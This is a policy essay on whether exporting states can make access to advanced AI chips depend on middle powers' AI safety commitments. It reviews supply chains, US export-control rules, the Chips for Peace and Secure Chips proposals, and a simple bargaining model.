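# Whether conditioning compute access on safety commitments can shape middle-power AI development

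## AI chips, middle powers and what conditional access means

Conditional access means supplying a technology only to importers that accept and keep to set terms. Exporting states have sold nuclear fuel, rocket technology and supercomputers this way for decades. Some researchers now want the states that control the supply of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to sell them only to countries that adopt agreed practices for developing and releasing AI models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a scheme in which a new agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI. A state without certified regulation could not import state-of-the-art chips. The Chips for Peace proposal is based on a similar exchange.

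Such a scheme would mostly affect middle powers, which are states with real economic or diplomatic weight that neither make leading AI chips on their own nor lead in frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). India, Brazil, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) fit this definition, while the United States and China do not. There is no agreed list, and some cases are borderline. South Korea, for instance, makes much of the memory that AI chips need but could not build a leading AI chip alone.

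### Why AI needs so many chips, and who makes them

"Compute" is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. It comes mostly from chips in data centres, which a developer can own or rent. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers using a vast body of data, and developers have found fairly reliably that more computation produces a better model. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2 four years earlier. Another ten-thousandfold increase by 2030, which Belfield thought possible, would take tens of millions of chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 and about five gigawatts of electricity. Running a finished model for millions of users also takes large numbers of chips.

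Better algorithms weaken the leverage that chips provide. According to *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 8,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in two years. Frontier developers have mostly used these savings to train stronger models, so their demand for chips keeps rising. But because any given capability requires fewer chips over time, withholding them can delay a country from reaching it for some years and probably cannot do more than that.

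CNAS favours using chips as a policy tool because they are physical objects with a narrow supply chain, whereas algorithms and know-how spread easily. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the world's AI chips but owns no factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates them using lithography machines, which print the circuits onto silicon with light. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only firm that makes the machines for the finest circuits. SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and advanced packaging joins the two. Google, Amazon and AMD design rival chips but depend on much the same factories and memory makers. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes this supply chain as increasingly strained by the growth in spending. According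 to Belfield, many steps in the AI chain have one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 worldwide for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters jointly control.

These few firms sit in several countries, and no government has territorial jurisdiction over all of them, so control is harder than it would seem with so few firms. Either the exporting states must agree to restrict the same goods on similar terms, which makes them a supplier regime, or one of them must find a legal way to control factories in the others.

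### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

US export regulations can apply to chips made abroad. They cover foreign-made goods with more than a minimal share of American content, and they extend further through the foreign direct product rule. The version of that rule for advanced computing, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has a product test and a destination test. To meet the product test, an item must be an advanced chip or a listed type of computer or component. It must also be either the direct product of listed US technology or software, or made in a plant that is, or has a major component that is, a product of such technology. As of April 2026, any destination in the world met the destination test. Chip designers rely on American software and TSMC's plants rely on American machines, so an Nvidia chip shipped from Taiwan to India is subject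 to US law even if it never enters the United States.

A sale can fall under US law without needing an export licence, which is a government's permission to ship a controlled item, often with terms attached. Whether it needs one depends on the item, the reason for controlling it and the country it is going to. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that when a sale does need a licence, officials may start from a presumption of denial, which comes close to a ban, or review each case on its merits. In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200 chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, provided that an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips first.

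The regulations sort destinations into lettered country groups, listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Group A holds members of the supplier regimes and other partners. Group D holds countries of concern, with separate columns for national security (D:1), nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile risks (D:2 to D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). Group E holds embargoed states and those that Washington regards as supporters of terrorism. A country can be in several groups at once, as Israel is in A and D. Moving to a different column can be a reward. In 2018 the Bureau moved India up to A:5 in recognition of its membership of three of the four main supplier regimes. Pakistan and Saudi Arabia are in Group D. The UAE is now in Group A, but a footnote limits one important licence exemption to approved entities there. A US rule of November 2026 applies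 the groups to AI chips, requiring licences for D:1, D:4 and D:5 and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), for five more countries, including Brazil and Indonesia.

### How little compute middle powers hold

Customs and production records give the best current evidence of where AI chips have gone. Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves roughly 18% for all other countries combined. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation in London, instead puts the share that the United States and China control together above 90%, while the consultancy Synergy Research Group has put the American share of worldwide capacity at 54%. Epoch's figure is the most useful here because it counts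 AI chips specifically and shows where they went.

Even rich countries with a long history in computing have little AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan, once leading hosts of supercomputers, as marginal hosts of AI supercomputers. A University of Oxford study, reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found AI data centres in only 33 countries, so many states have none.

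The 18% figure also overstates how much compute middle powers control, because a chip located in a country may belong to a foreign company. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies run data centres on several continents. A middle power can get compute in three ways, and a condition on supply works differently in each.

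- Its own firms or agencies can buy chips and run them at home. Here the export licence is the main point of control. After delivery the supplier has little hold over those particular chips, but the owner will want the next generation, and repairs.
- A foreign company can build and operate a data centre in the country. The host government has authority over what happens on its territory. The company's home government also has authority, because states may regulate their own nationals abroad, companies included.
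- Users can rent computing time over the internet from a data centre anywhere. No chip crosses their border, so an import condition on their country may never touch them, yet the provider can close the account at once.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how common the second arrangement is. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States and recorded each operator's nationality. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of total investment. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share of investment was 56%. Domestic operators outside China had 11% of investment overall and 19% for AI. These figures are rough because they use investment as a proxy for computing capacity, the data end in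 2024, and projects with no identifiable operator account for 36% of the value. Still, the nationalities of the unidentified operators would have to be heavily skewed to overturn the main finding, which is that building data centres at home has often meant inviting American companies to run them.

The same gap between place and ownership appears throughout the industry. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) break the AI supply chain into 137 elements and identify which ones each country's companies supply and which take place on its territory. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one takes place in Switzerland, while Vietnamese companies supply one and Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov point out that neither link alone gives the government control. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins examine the idea that hosting compute gives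 a state a basis for governing AI. That idea needs the same caution, because a host can inspect a building and cut its power but may have no say over which models a foreign tenant trains there or whom it serves.

This gives the United States a second lever for conditional access, because Washington can instruct American operators about chips they have already installed abroad. It also means that the government asked to make a promise about AI development may not control much of it.

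### Safety commitments and security commitments

Much of the argument depends on what kind of commitment the importer makes. A safety commitment covers how developers build, test or release AI models. Under Belfield's scheme, for example, companies would share their safety test results with the government, and independent bodies would eventually run their own tests before release. A security commitment covers protecting the chips, the data centre or the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft, diversion to a forbidden user or use, or access by the wrong people. The January 2025 US rule on the spread of AI technology included security requirements for storing advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

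Security and safety commitments can overlap, since a developer's safeguards no longer apply once a model is stolen. But an importer can keep one commitment and ignore the other. A well-guarded data centre that accounts for every chip and serves no forbidden customers could still train a model that helps people make biological weapons, without anyone having tested it. A developer could also test its model carefully but leave the weights on a poorly defended server. Suppliers have reason to insist on security terms whatever they think about AI safety, because those terms help keep their technology from rivals. Importers' acceptance of security terms is therefore weak evidence that suppliers would demand safety terms, or that importers would keep them.

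### From scarce chips to changed conduct

Five things have to happen for conditional access to change how a middle power develops AI.

1. *The supplier holds something scarce.* The danger is an outside supplier, a state or firm able to sell a substitute without the terms. The obvious candidate is Huawei of China, and Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That sounds negligible, but it is less so beside the needs of a single middle power, which are also small. The chips stay scarce partly because Chinese buyers want Huawei's output themselves.
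2. *The supplier attaches terms.* It has to care enough about the terms to risk losing sales over them, and the other suppliers have to ask for much the same. For safety commitments, the terms must also say what a developer is to do in enough detail that someone could tell whether it had been done.
3. *Someone checks.* End-use verification, in export control, means confirming that an item is where, and used as, the buyer promised. Counting chips in a hall is a fairly well-defined job. Finding out whether a company tested its model honestly is a different one, and inspectors trained for the first may be no help with the second.
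4. *The supplier can withdraw supply, and the importer believes it would.* Chips already delivered go on working, so the threat lies in falling behind. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. At that pace a country with 1% of the total whose imports stopped would have about 0.4% a year later and 0.15% after two. Nuclear fuel burns up and must be replaced; chips lose their value because everyone else is buying more of them. If growth slowed, the threat would weaken with it.
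5. *The importer changes its conduct.* It might instead sign and carry on as before, buy elsewhere, do without, or start building its own. And the change has to come from the condition. A government that meant to require safety testing anyway has given up nothing for its chips, and one with no developer anywhere near the frontier can promise to regulate frontier models at almost no cost, at least until it has some.

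## The proposed bargain and when a state would accept it

How an importer responds to a condition depends on what the supplier offers, what it asks in return and whether the importer can rely on it. Two proposals spell this out more fully than most. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) combines safety regulation with a promise to share the benefits of AI. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, written in 2024 and posted in 2025, would make imports of advanced chips depend on certified regulation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists an earlier proposal to certify whole jurisdictions, made in 2023 by Robert Trager and others.

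### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe borrows the name from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech proposing to promote the peaceful uses of nuclear energy while limiting its dangers. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to a shared standard. Developers would test each model for particular dangerous capabilities before releasing it. If a model had them, shared rules would determine whether and how the developer could release it. Otherwise, each government could treat the model as it liked. Governments would find the relevant developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing, without monitoring nearly everyone else.

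In return, the states that gain most from AI would pay to spread the gains, above all to members in the Global South. They could provide cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity to run them, or cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to take the lead in choosing the form of support, partly because many feel that the equivalent nuclear programmes fell short of what the nuclear powers promised.

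Members would also work together to stop outsiders from building or acquiring high-risk systems, by requiring developers to protect model weights and coordinating export controls on chips, cloud computing and perhaps the weights themselves. At first this could resemble COCOM, the committee through which Western states coordinated export controls during the Cold War. An international body would issue the standards, and each member state would write them into its own law. Inspectors from the body, reviewers from other member states and the intelligence services of the larger members would look for lapses. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

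O'Keefe concedes that the scheme has several weaknesses. AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Nuclear inspection took decades to develop, and nobody knows whether inspectors could verify AI commitments at an acceptable cost. Arms-control bodies are often underfunded. If China builds an independent chip industry, the scheme will be much weaker unless China joins. It also works best when private companies develop frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that builds its own models or protects a national champion may regulate them leniently. This last problem could be worse in middle powers, which may each have only one sizeable developer.

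If a benefit-sharing agreement gives members chips and model weights outright, a state can leave and still keep them. O'Keefe therefore wants benefits that strengthen the recipient without giving it a way to gain from defecting, but leaves open how to design them.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's proposal starts with the hardware and adds the safety condition last. Belfield models the agreement on Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to states outside IAEA safeguards (the agency's inspections and accounting). The agreement would develop in four phases.

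1. *Registry.* Every state-of-the-art AI chip gets a unique identifier, and companies report each transfer. Reports from six firms would be enough to begin with: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. *Chain of custody.* The last recorded holder answers for a chip that goes missing. Auditors check a random sample, since a data centre able to train a frontier model needs too many chips to hide easily.
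3. *On-chip features.* New chips carry hardware that can confirm their location, limit how many of them work together, or stop them from working unless an outside party keeps renewing its permission.
4. *Denial.* Participating states stop selling large quantities of these chips to any country that the new international agency has not found compliant. A country that later comes into line can buy again.

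The first three phases are about security, and nothing obliges the suppliers to go on to the fourth. Belfield treats this as an advantage, since stronger controls now preserve the option of adding a safety condition later. But a supplier could build all the controls and never use them for AI safety.

Belfield argues that suppliers would take the last step because governments that regulate their own developers will not want to equip a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven, that would undercut them. This seems right for those governments, but a haven would do little to undercut a supplier whose own rules are weak. Importers would join to keep buying each new generation of chips.

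Belfield acknowledges that the proposal risks smuggling, resentment and tension with China. A ban also encourages those excluded to develop their own chips or methods that need less computing power. Critics of the NPT object that it allows some states to have a dangerous technology and forbids it to others, and Belfield expects the same complaint about this proposal. The UAE and Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips and had no effective frontier regulation at the time, could resent any limit. More fundamentally, the proposal assumes that more computing power will keep producing better models. Belfield grants that the case would be much weaker if this trend failed, algorithms improved greatly, or developers could spread training across many small sites.

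### What else a supplier might want from its chips

Both proposals assume that the United States would choose to use its influence to promote AI safety. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) drew on dozens of interviews with companies, officials and analysts in the United States, Abu Dhabi, Bangalore and Riyadh, and found three competing ideas of what American chip exports are for.

Advocates of *control* would keep advanced AI within a small club of close allies, which would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the UAE. They tend to expect dramatic advances within a few years and worry that a host government could steal a model or seize a data centre, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. They also fear that more competitors would make the race to build advanced AI less safe.

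Advocates of *diffusion* would sell as widely and as quickly as possible. They usually expect AI to spread through economies over decades, as electricity did, and want American firms established before Chinese ones arrive. They think export bans mostly create competitors. They cite Britain's attempt to keep its textile machinery to itself during the Industrial Revolution, which they say lost British firms foreign customers and gave other countries an advantage.

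*Leverage* means selling only if the buyer does something in return. The conditions could include AI safety or security measures, such as reporting incidents, protecting model weights, founding a national AI safety institute, or making data centres identify their customers. But the United States could just as easily ask a country to drop Huawei, grant a military base, reduce a trade imbalance, or vote with it at the United Nations.

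A supplier can set a safety condition only under a leverage strategy, because it would offer no compute to most middle powers under control and would sell without conditions under diffusion. Even under leverage, safety competes with the supplier's other demands, and an importer that has already given up its Chinese equipment and its preferred trade terms has less reason to accept another. Supporters of a safety condition share much of the control camp's alarm about advanced AI, but their plan requires the supplier to sell compute to middle powers.

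Winter-Levy also describes practical problems with such deals. If Washington overestimates how badly others need its chips, it loses the sale and perhaps the partner. Negotiation also takes time. Microsoft complained about the wait for licences to equip its partnership with G42, the UAE's leading AI company, even after G42 had reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment. According to Emirati sources, Beijing cited the delay as proof that the Americans were unreliable. Country-by-country quotas would also offend governments by showing each one exactly how much Washington trusted it.

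Attaching the condition to the chip would leave less to negotiate. Tao Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, published by rebuilding.tech, proposed lowering the limit on licence-free sales to less trusted destinations from the equivalent of 1,700 H100 chips per firm per year to 200, while keeping the higher limit for chips with certified security features. The importing government would not have to promise anything, so the scheme would do little to change how that government regulates AI.

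Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects more broadly that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because smugglers evade the controls, developers find ways to do more with less computing power, and the gains from AI increasingly depend on how widely people use it. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model despite the controls. The paper proposes combining chip controls with limits on large training runs, the use of finished models and access through the cloud.

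Much of this concerns denying chips to China, and only some of it carries over to a bargain with a middle power. Smuggling matters less when the buyer can get chips legally by signing. DeepSeek shows that a well-staffed company can work around scarcity, but not that chips no longer matter, and Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese firms' computing power. American inconsistency is a bigger problem for conditional access. The Trump administration scrapped the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule in May 2025, then relaxed controls on some advanced chips and put a 25% tariff on them while Congress was trying to tighten the controls. A government deciding whether to rely on American chips for a decade would reasonably ask how long any promise of supply will last.

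### The arithmetic of signing and of keeping one's word

The effect of that doubt is easier to see with a small model. Let *V* be the value of access to the chips and *C* the cost of complying with the terms. *A* is the value of the best alternative to signing, which might be older chips, rented computing, another supplier or doing without. There is a chance *q* that the supplier cuts off a buyer that has kept its word, and *F* is what the buyer has left after a cut-off. Accepting makes sense if

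(1 − *q*)*V* + *qF* − *C* ≥ *A*

A government that has signed may still be tempted to cheat, for instance by letting a favoured company skip its safety tests. Let *G* be the gain from cheating and *p* the chance of detection, and suppose that detection leads to a cut-off. Keeping the terms makes sense if

*p*(*V* − *F*) ≥ *G*

In an illustrative case with arbitrary units, *V* = 100, *C* = 15, *A* = 60, *F* = 20 and *G* = 15. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real country. Signing is then worth 85 − 80*q*, which drops below the alternative of 60 once *q* exceeds about 0.31. The state keeps the terms only if 80*p* is at least 15, so *p* must be about 0.19 or more.

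A one-in-five chance of being caught is enough to deter this buyer from cheating. The requirement on the supplier is stricter than it looks, because *q* covers the whole life of the deal. An annual risk of just over 7% adds up to 0.31 over five years, and a buyer that has watched American chip policy change with each administration could plausibly expect a risk that high.

The gap *V* − *F* measures how much a cut-off would hurt, which is one way of measuring dependence. Rearranging the two conditions gives (*V* − *C* − *A*)/(*V* − *F*) as the highest tolerable *q* and *G*/(*V* − *F*) as the lowest sufficient *p*. If *F* falls, a smaller chance of detection is enough to deter the buyer from cheating, but the buyer will also refuse to sign at a lower risk of betrayal. The table shows some variations, with *C* and *G* fixed at 15.

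| Illustrative case | *V* | *A* | *F* | Signing pays if *q* is at most | Compliance pays if *p* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 60 | 20 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| A cut-off leaves nothing | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Poor alternatives from the start | 100 | 30 | 20 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Extra benefits that end with a cut-off | 120 | 60 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Extra benefits that the buyer keeps | 120 | 60 | 40 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
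| Better substitutes for new chips | 100 | 75 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The second row shows roughly what remote shut-off would do. Without it, a country that loses its supplier keeps the chips already in its data centres. Belfield wants the feature to disable smuggled chips, but a buyer will notice that the same signal could disable chips it bought legally.

A dependent buyer may still sign. In the third row, the buyer has poor options whether or not it signs, so it accepts readily. A buyer is reluctant when it has decent options now and would lose them by signing, either because the terms require it to remove a rival's equipment or because its own chip programme would decline. Suppliers like exclusivity, but in this model it lowers *F* and makes the deal harder to close.

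Rows four and five quantify O'Keefe's worry about benefit-sharing. Extra benefits always make signing more attractive, but they strengthen compliance only if the supplier can withdraw them. That condition favours subsidised access to a model over a gift of chips or weights.

The compliance condition sets the required chance of detection too low, for two reasons. First, it assumes that a supplier will act whenever it detects cheating. If the supplier would act only half the time, perhaps because its own companies want the sales, the required chance of detection doubles to about 0.38. Second, it omits *q*, the chance that the buyer loses its chips even if it complies, which reduces what the buyer gains by complying. If the two risks are independent, the test becomes *p*(1 − *q*)(*V* − *F*) ≥ *G*. With *q* at 0.3, the buyer complies only if *p* is at least 0.27. An unreliable supplier therefore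 has to inspect more, but it may not be able to do so for AI safety. Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has said current model evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

Doubt about the supplier is central in research on coercion. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) argues that even severe and believable threats can fail if the target does not believe that compliance will spare it. Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* finds that strong states get their way only about a third of the time. It calls the difficulty an "assurance dilemma", because whatever makes a threat more credible tends to make the promise of restraint less credible. The nuclear cases behind that argument (South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran) involved harsher threats than a lost chip order, but the argument still applies because a supplier that can stop shipments with one signature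 can do so even when the buyer complies.

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that whether others believe an assurance depends on power and a reputation for restraint. A supplier could try to build such a reputation, or it could limit its own discretion by publishing the grounds for a cut-off and making any cut-off depend on the agreement of other supplier states. O'Keefe suggests procedures to restrain the more powerful members from acting unilaterally. The proposal treats these procedures as a detail of managing allies, but they may be as important to the bargain's success as the inspectors.

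### How states respond to dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman explained in 1945 how trade gives one country power over another. If a small country gets most of an essential good from a large one, and the large one hardly needs its trade, a threat to stop trading puts pressure only on the small one. In *International Power*, Liu and Yang (2025) measured this power by comparing how much of each kind of good two countries import from each other, giving more weight to goods that are hard to replace. By this measure, Taiwan has considerable power over many larger economies because of its semiconductors.

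They then compared the measure with 19 million recorded events between governments from 2001 to 2021. When one country's power over another rose by one standard deviation, diplomatic engagement and negotiation between them increased by 38% in the following year, or by 19% at the median. The effect was stronger for complex goods and goods with few substitutes, and AI chips fit both descriptions well. Liu and Yang say they cannot judge what the contacts achieved, so their result supports the modest claim that dependence leads importers to negotiate, but does not show that they concede more.

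Their other main finding is less encouraging for a supplier. To see how states react when a partner becomes less friendly, they looked at close elections whose winners moved their country away from others. The other countries responded largely by importing less from it, before any dispute. In the model's terms, they were giving up some trade to raise *F*. Importers of AI chips have the same motive, and those that cannot switch today can still start preparing to. But they have fewer ways to act on it, since Chinese alternatives remain scarce. A November 2026 report from Epoch AI put the computing capacity of a large Huawei data centre at 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre.

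Hirschman later criticised his own theory for considering only the means of punishment. Hirschman (1978), in *Beyond asymmetry*, observed that the weaker country may want its freedom more than the stronger one wants to dominate it, and that it can give the relationship its full attention while the stronger one has to divide its attention among many countries. Both points seem to apply to AI safety terms. Washington would have dozens of importers to watch and many other things to ask of them, whereas control over its own AI industry may be a top priority for the importer.

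Drezner (1999) argues in *The Sanctions Paradox* that a state's response to economic pressure also depends on how many future quarrels it expects with the sender. A state that expects many fears that giving way now will weaken it in all of them, while a state that expects few can consider the immediate costs on their own. Drezner contrasts Iraq with Israel. United Nations sanctions cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product after 1990, yet Iraq conceded nothing except under additional military threats. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel, a close friend, over the building of settlements, and a new Israeli government agreed to freeze new settlements the following year. Statistical tests in Drezner (1998), *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, strongly supported the model.

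Senders are more reluctant to threaten allies than adversaries, even though allies would concede more. A chip condition would therefore work best on friendly states such as Japan or the United Kingdom, which may well regulate AI without it. A country that expects regular disputes with Washington would treat the safety terms as a precedent. If it put the damage to its future bargaining position at 10 in the illustrative case, the highest *q* it would accept would fall from 0.31 to 0.19.

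Drezner's theory is about threats to interrupt an existing exchange, and a conditional offer of chips need not be one. Whether it is depends largely on the importer's current access. Conditional access is an improvement for a country that has had trouble getting licences, but a threat to one that has been buying freely, which will probably resist the terms more. Acting early also has some advantage. Nicholas Miller's research on nuclear proliferation found that the threat of American sanctions had most of its effect on dependent states that had not yet begun a weapons programme.

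### How much of AI development depends on new chips

A safety condition on chips can affect only work that requires chips, and it most directly affects companies that want to train large new models. Few middle powers have such a company, and most are more likely to adapt an existing model.

They can do this with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), written by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, describes them as one of the main routes to AI capacity for countries that could never train a leading model. Smaller versions run on ordinary servers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures of performance. Open models are still an imperfect substitute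 for the best closed ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the performance gap between them closed briefly in 2024 but reopened in 2025.

Adaptation can also undo a developer's safety work. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safeguards by training it further on as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The same method worked on an open-weight model and on a closed one whose owner let customers adjust it. Restrictions on chip imports could not prevent training on such a small scale. A country could therefore keep every promise about its large training runs while people within its borders stripped the safeguards from models that others had trained.

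The price of using AI is also falling quickly. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been dropping about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $6,000 in two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower decline of 5 to 10 times a year, at which the same work would still fall to between $10,000 and $40,000 in two years.

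These figures describe the cost of using trained models. The cost of training has fallen more slowly, halving every eight months according to CNAS, or a little under threefold a year. Gomes argues that cheap access to someone else's model does not enable a country to train its own, and may replace dependence on foreign chips with dependence on a foreign service.

The effect of falling costs on the supplier's leverage therefore depends on what the importer wants. If a government wants AI for hospitals, schools and tax offices, and can accept models a year or two behind the best, its alternatives improve every year whether or not it signs, and so does its position after a cut-off. This is the last row of the table, where the buyer tolerates less risk from the supplier and inspectors have to catch more cheating. The government will still want chips, since people use AI more when it costs less,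 but it can wait for them or use older ones. A government that wants a company at the frontier doesn't gain this flexibility, because its rivals' costs fall too.

This is fairly well suited to preventing disasters caused by the most advanced new models, because the condition most affects the developers who might build them. It is poorly suited to preventing misuse of models already in circulation, which offer more capabilities each year. Suppliers could respond by covering smaller training runs. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, the lowest of which would cover a model the size of GPT-2. But a lower threshold brings more companies under the rules and raises *C* for every importer, and developers have less need for the newest chips when their training runs are smaller.

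## What the United States has required of chip importers since 2023

The United States already places conditions on AI chip exports. Since 2023 it has told importers who may use the chips and how operators must guard them, and for a time it planned to limit how many each country could have. It has set almost no requirements for the models that developers train on them. The conditions have also been short-lived. In May 2025 the Commerce Department abandoned the most ambitious set two days before companies had to start complying.

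### Licences for countries and for Chinese companies

The first American controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied to China. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the licence requirement to most countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. It also made the requirement depend on where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters. According to the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the requirement applies to a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

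The controls measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, the threshold for the strictest category. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of nearly 16,000. Because TPP can be summed across chips, the government can also use it to limit the computing power of a data centre or a country.

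BIS wanted to keep advanced chips from foreign militaries and intelligence services, which it expected to use AI for planning, electronic warfare and mass surveillance. Officials could attach terms to an individual licence, but the rule did not list conditions that importers could meet to secure chips. Companies in India, Brazil and Malaysia could mostly keep buying chips without a licence.

### Approved data centres

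Licensing each shipment is slow, and a licence alone gives the supplier little information about what happens after delivery. In a rule issued at the end of September 2024, BIS offered data-centre operators a single review instead. An operator that passed became a "validated end user" and could receive chips without further licences. Applicants had to disclose, among other things, their current and potential customers, their dealings with companies on US sanctions lists, their security plans and how much compute each use required (Federal Register, 2024). Once approved, an operator had to report twice a year on its chips, its customers and how those customers used the chips, and let American officials inspect the site. BIS expected about ten applications.

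Approval also required the operator's government to assure Washington of the "safe and secure use" of the technology. No other published rule came so close to requesting a safety commitment from a foreign government. But BIS did not define safe use, and most of its criteria for judging an operator concerned compliance with export controls and the misuse or diversion of computing power. The wording allowed officials to ask for model testing but did not require them to do so.

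### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader set of rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a licence to send an advanced chip anywhere, then relaxed the requirement according to the destination.

Eighteen partners, including the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy almost freely. A buyer there had to certify that it would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent them enough compute to train a frontier model. Arms-embargoed countries and Macau still faced a presumption of denial. All other countries, from India and Brazil to Switzerland and the UAE, fell between these two groups, and their companies could get chips in several ways:

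- *Small purchases.* A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.
- *The country cap.* BIS would normally approve licences until a country's total reached 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) for the whole of 2025 to 2027, and would then refuse them.
- *The raised cap.* BIS could raise that limit by up to 100% for a country whose government promised to protect the chips in line with US security interests.
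- *Approved operators.* A validated operator could build up to 633 million TPP in a country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. None of this counted towards the country cap.

The last of these allowed the most chips. A government that gave the assurances could gain at most another 50,000 H100s for its whole country, while by 2027 one approved operator could install more than six times the basic national cap. An operator in this middle group could qualify only after its government reached an arrangement with Washington, and BIS could revoke the operator's status if either government later ended the arrangement.

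BIS set even approved operators' limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need. Companies from partner countries could get a single approval to build almost anywhere, but they could place no more than a quarter of their AI computing power outside partner countries and no more than 7% in any one non-partner country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

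The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the full terms for approved operators in *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. An outside assessor had to certify the data centre every year against a strict federal cybersecurity standard. The server area could have no windows, and the site needed either a roving guard or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to keep frontier model weights on dedicated devices and restrict any connection through which someone could extract them within six months.

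The operator also had to show that it no longer depended on Chinese AI chips or advanced networking equipment, and to follow American limits on investing in China even if it was not an American company. It had to ensure that nobody used the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses.

One term applied directly to AI development. An approved operator needed American permission to train a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) with more than 10²⁶ operations outside the partner countries. This requirement applied regardless of how carefully the model was tested. An approved Indian operator with excellent safety testing would still have needed permission, while under this rule a British company could train such a model at home with no safety testing.

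BIS also required licences to export the weights of these models, even if a foreign developer had trained them abroad on chips subject to US law. It exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. It also left published weights uncontrolled, because it judged that for now the benefits of open models outweighed the risks. The operator terms expressly allowed companies to publish weights, so an approved operator could have released an untested open model without breaking the terms.

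### From abandonment to the draft of March 2026

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced plans to rescind and replace the rule, and BIS said it would not enforce it in the meantime. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

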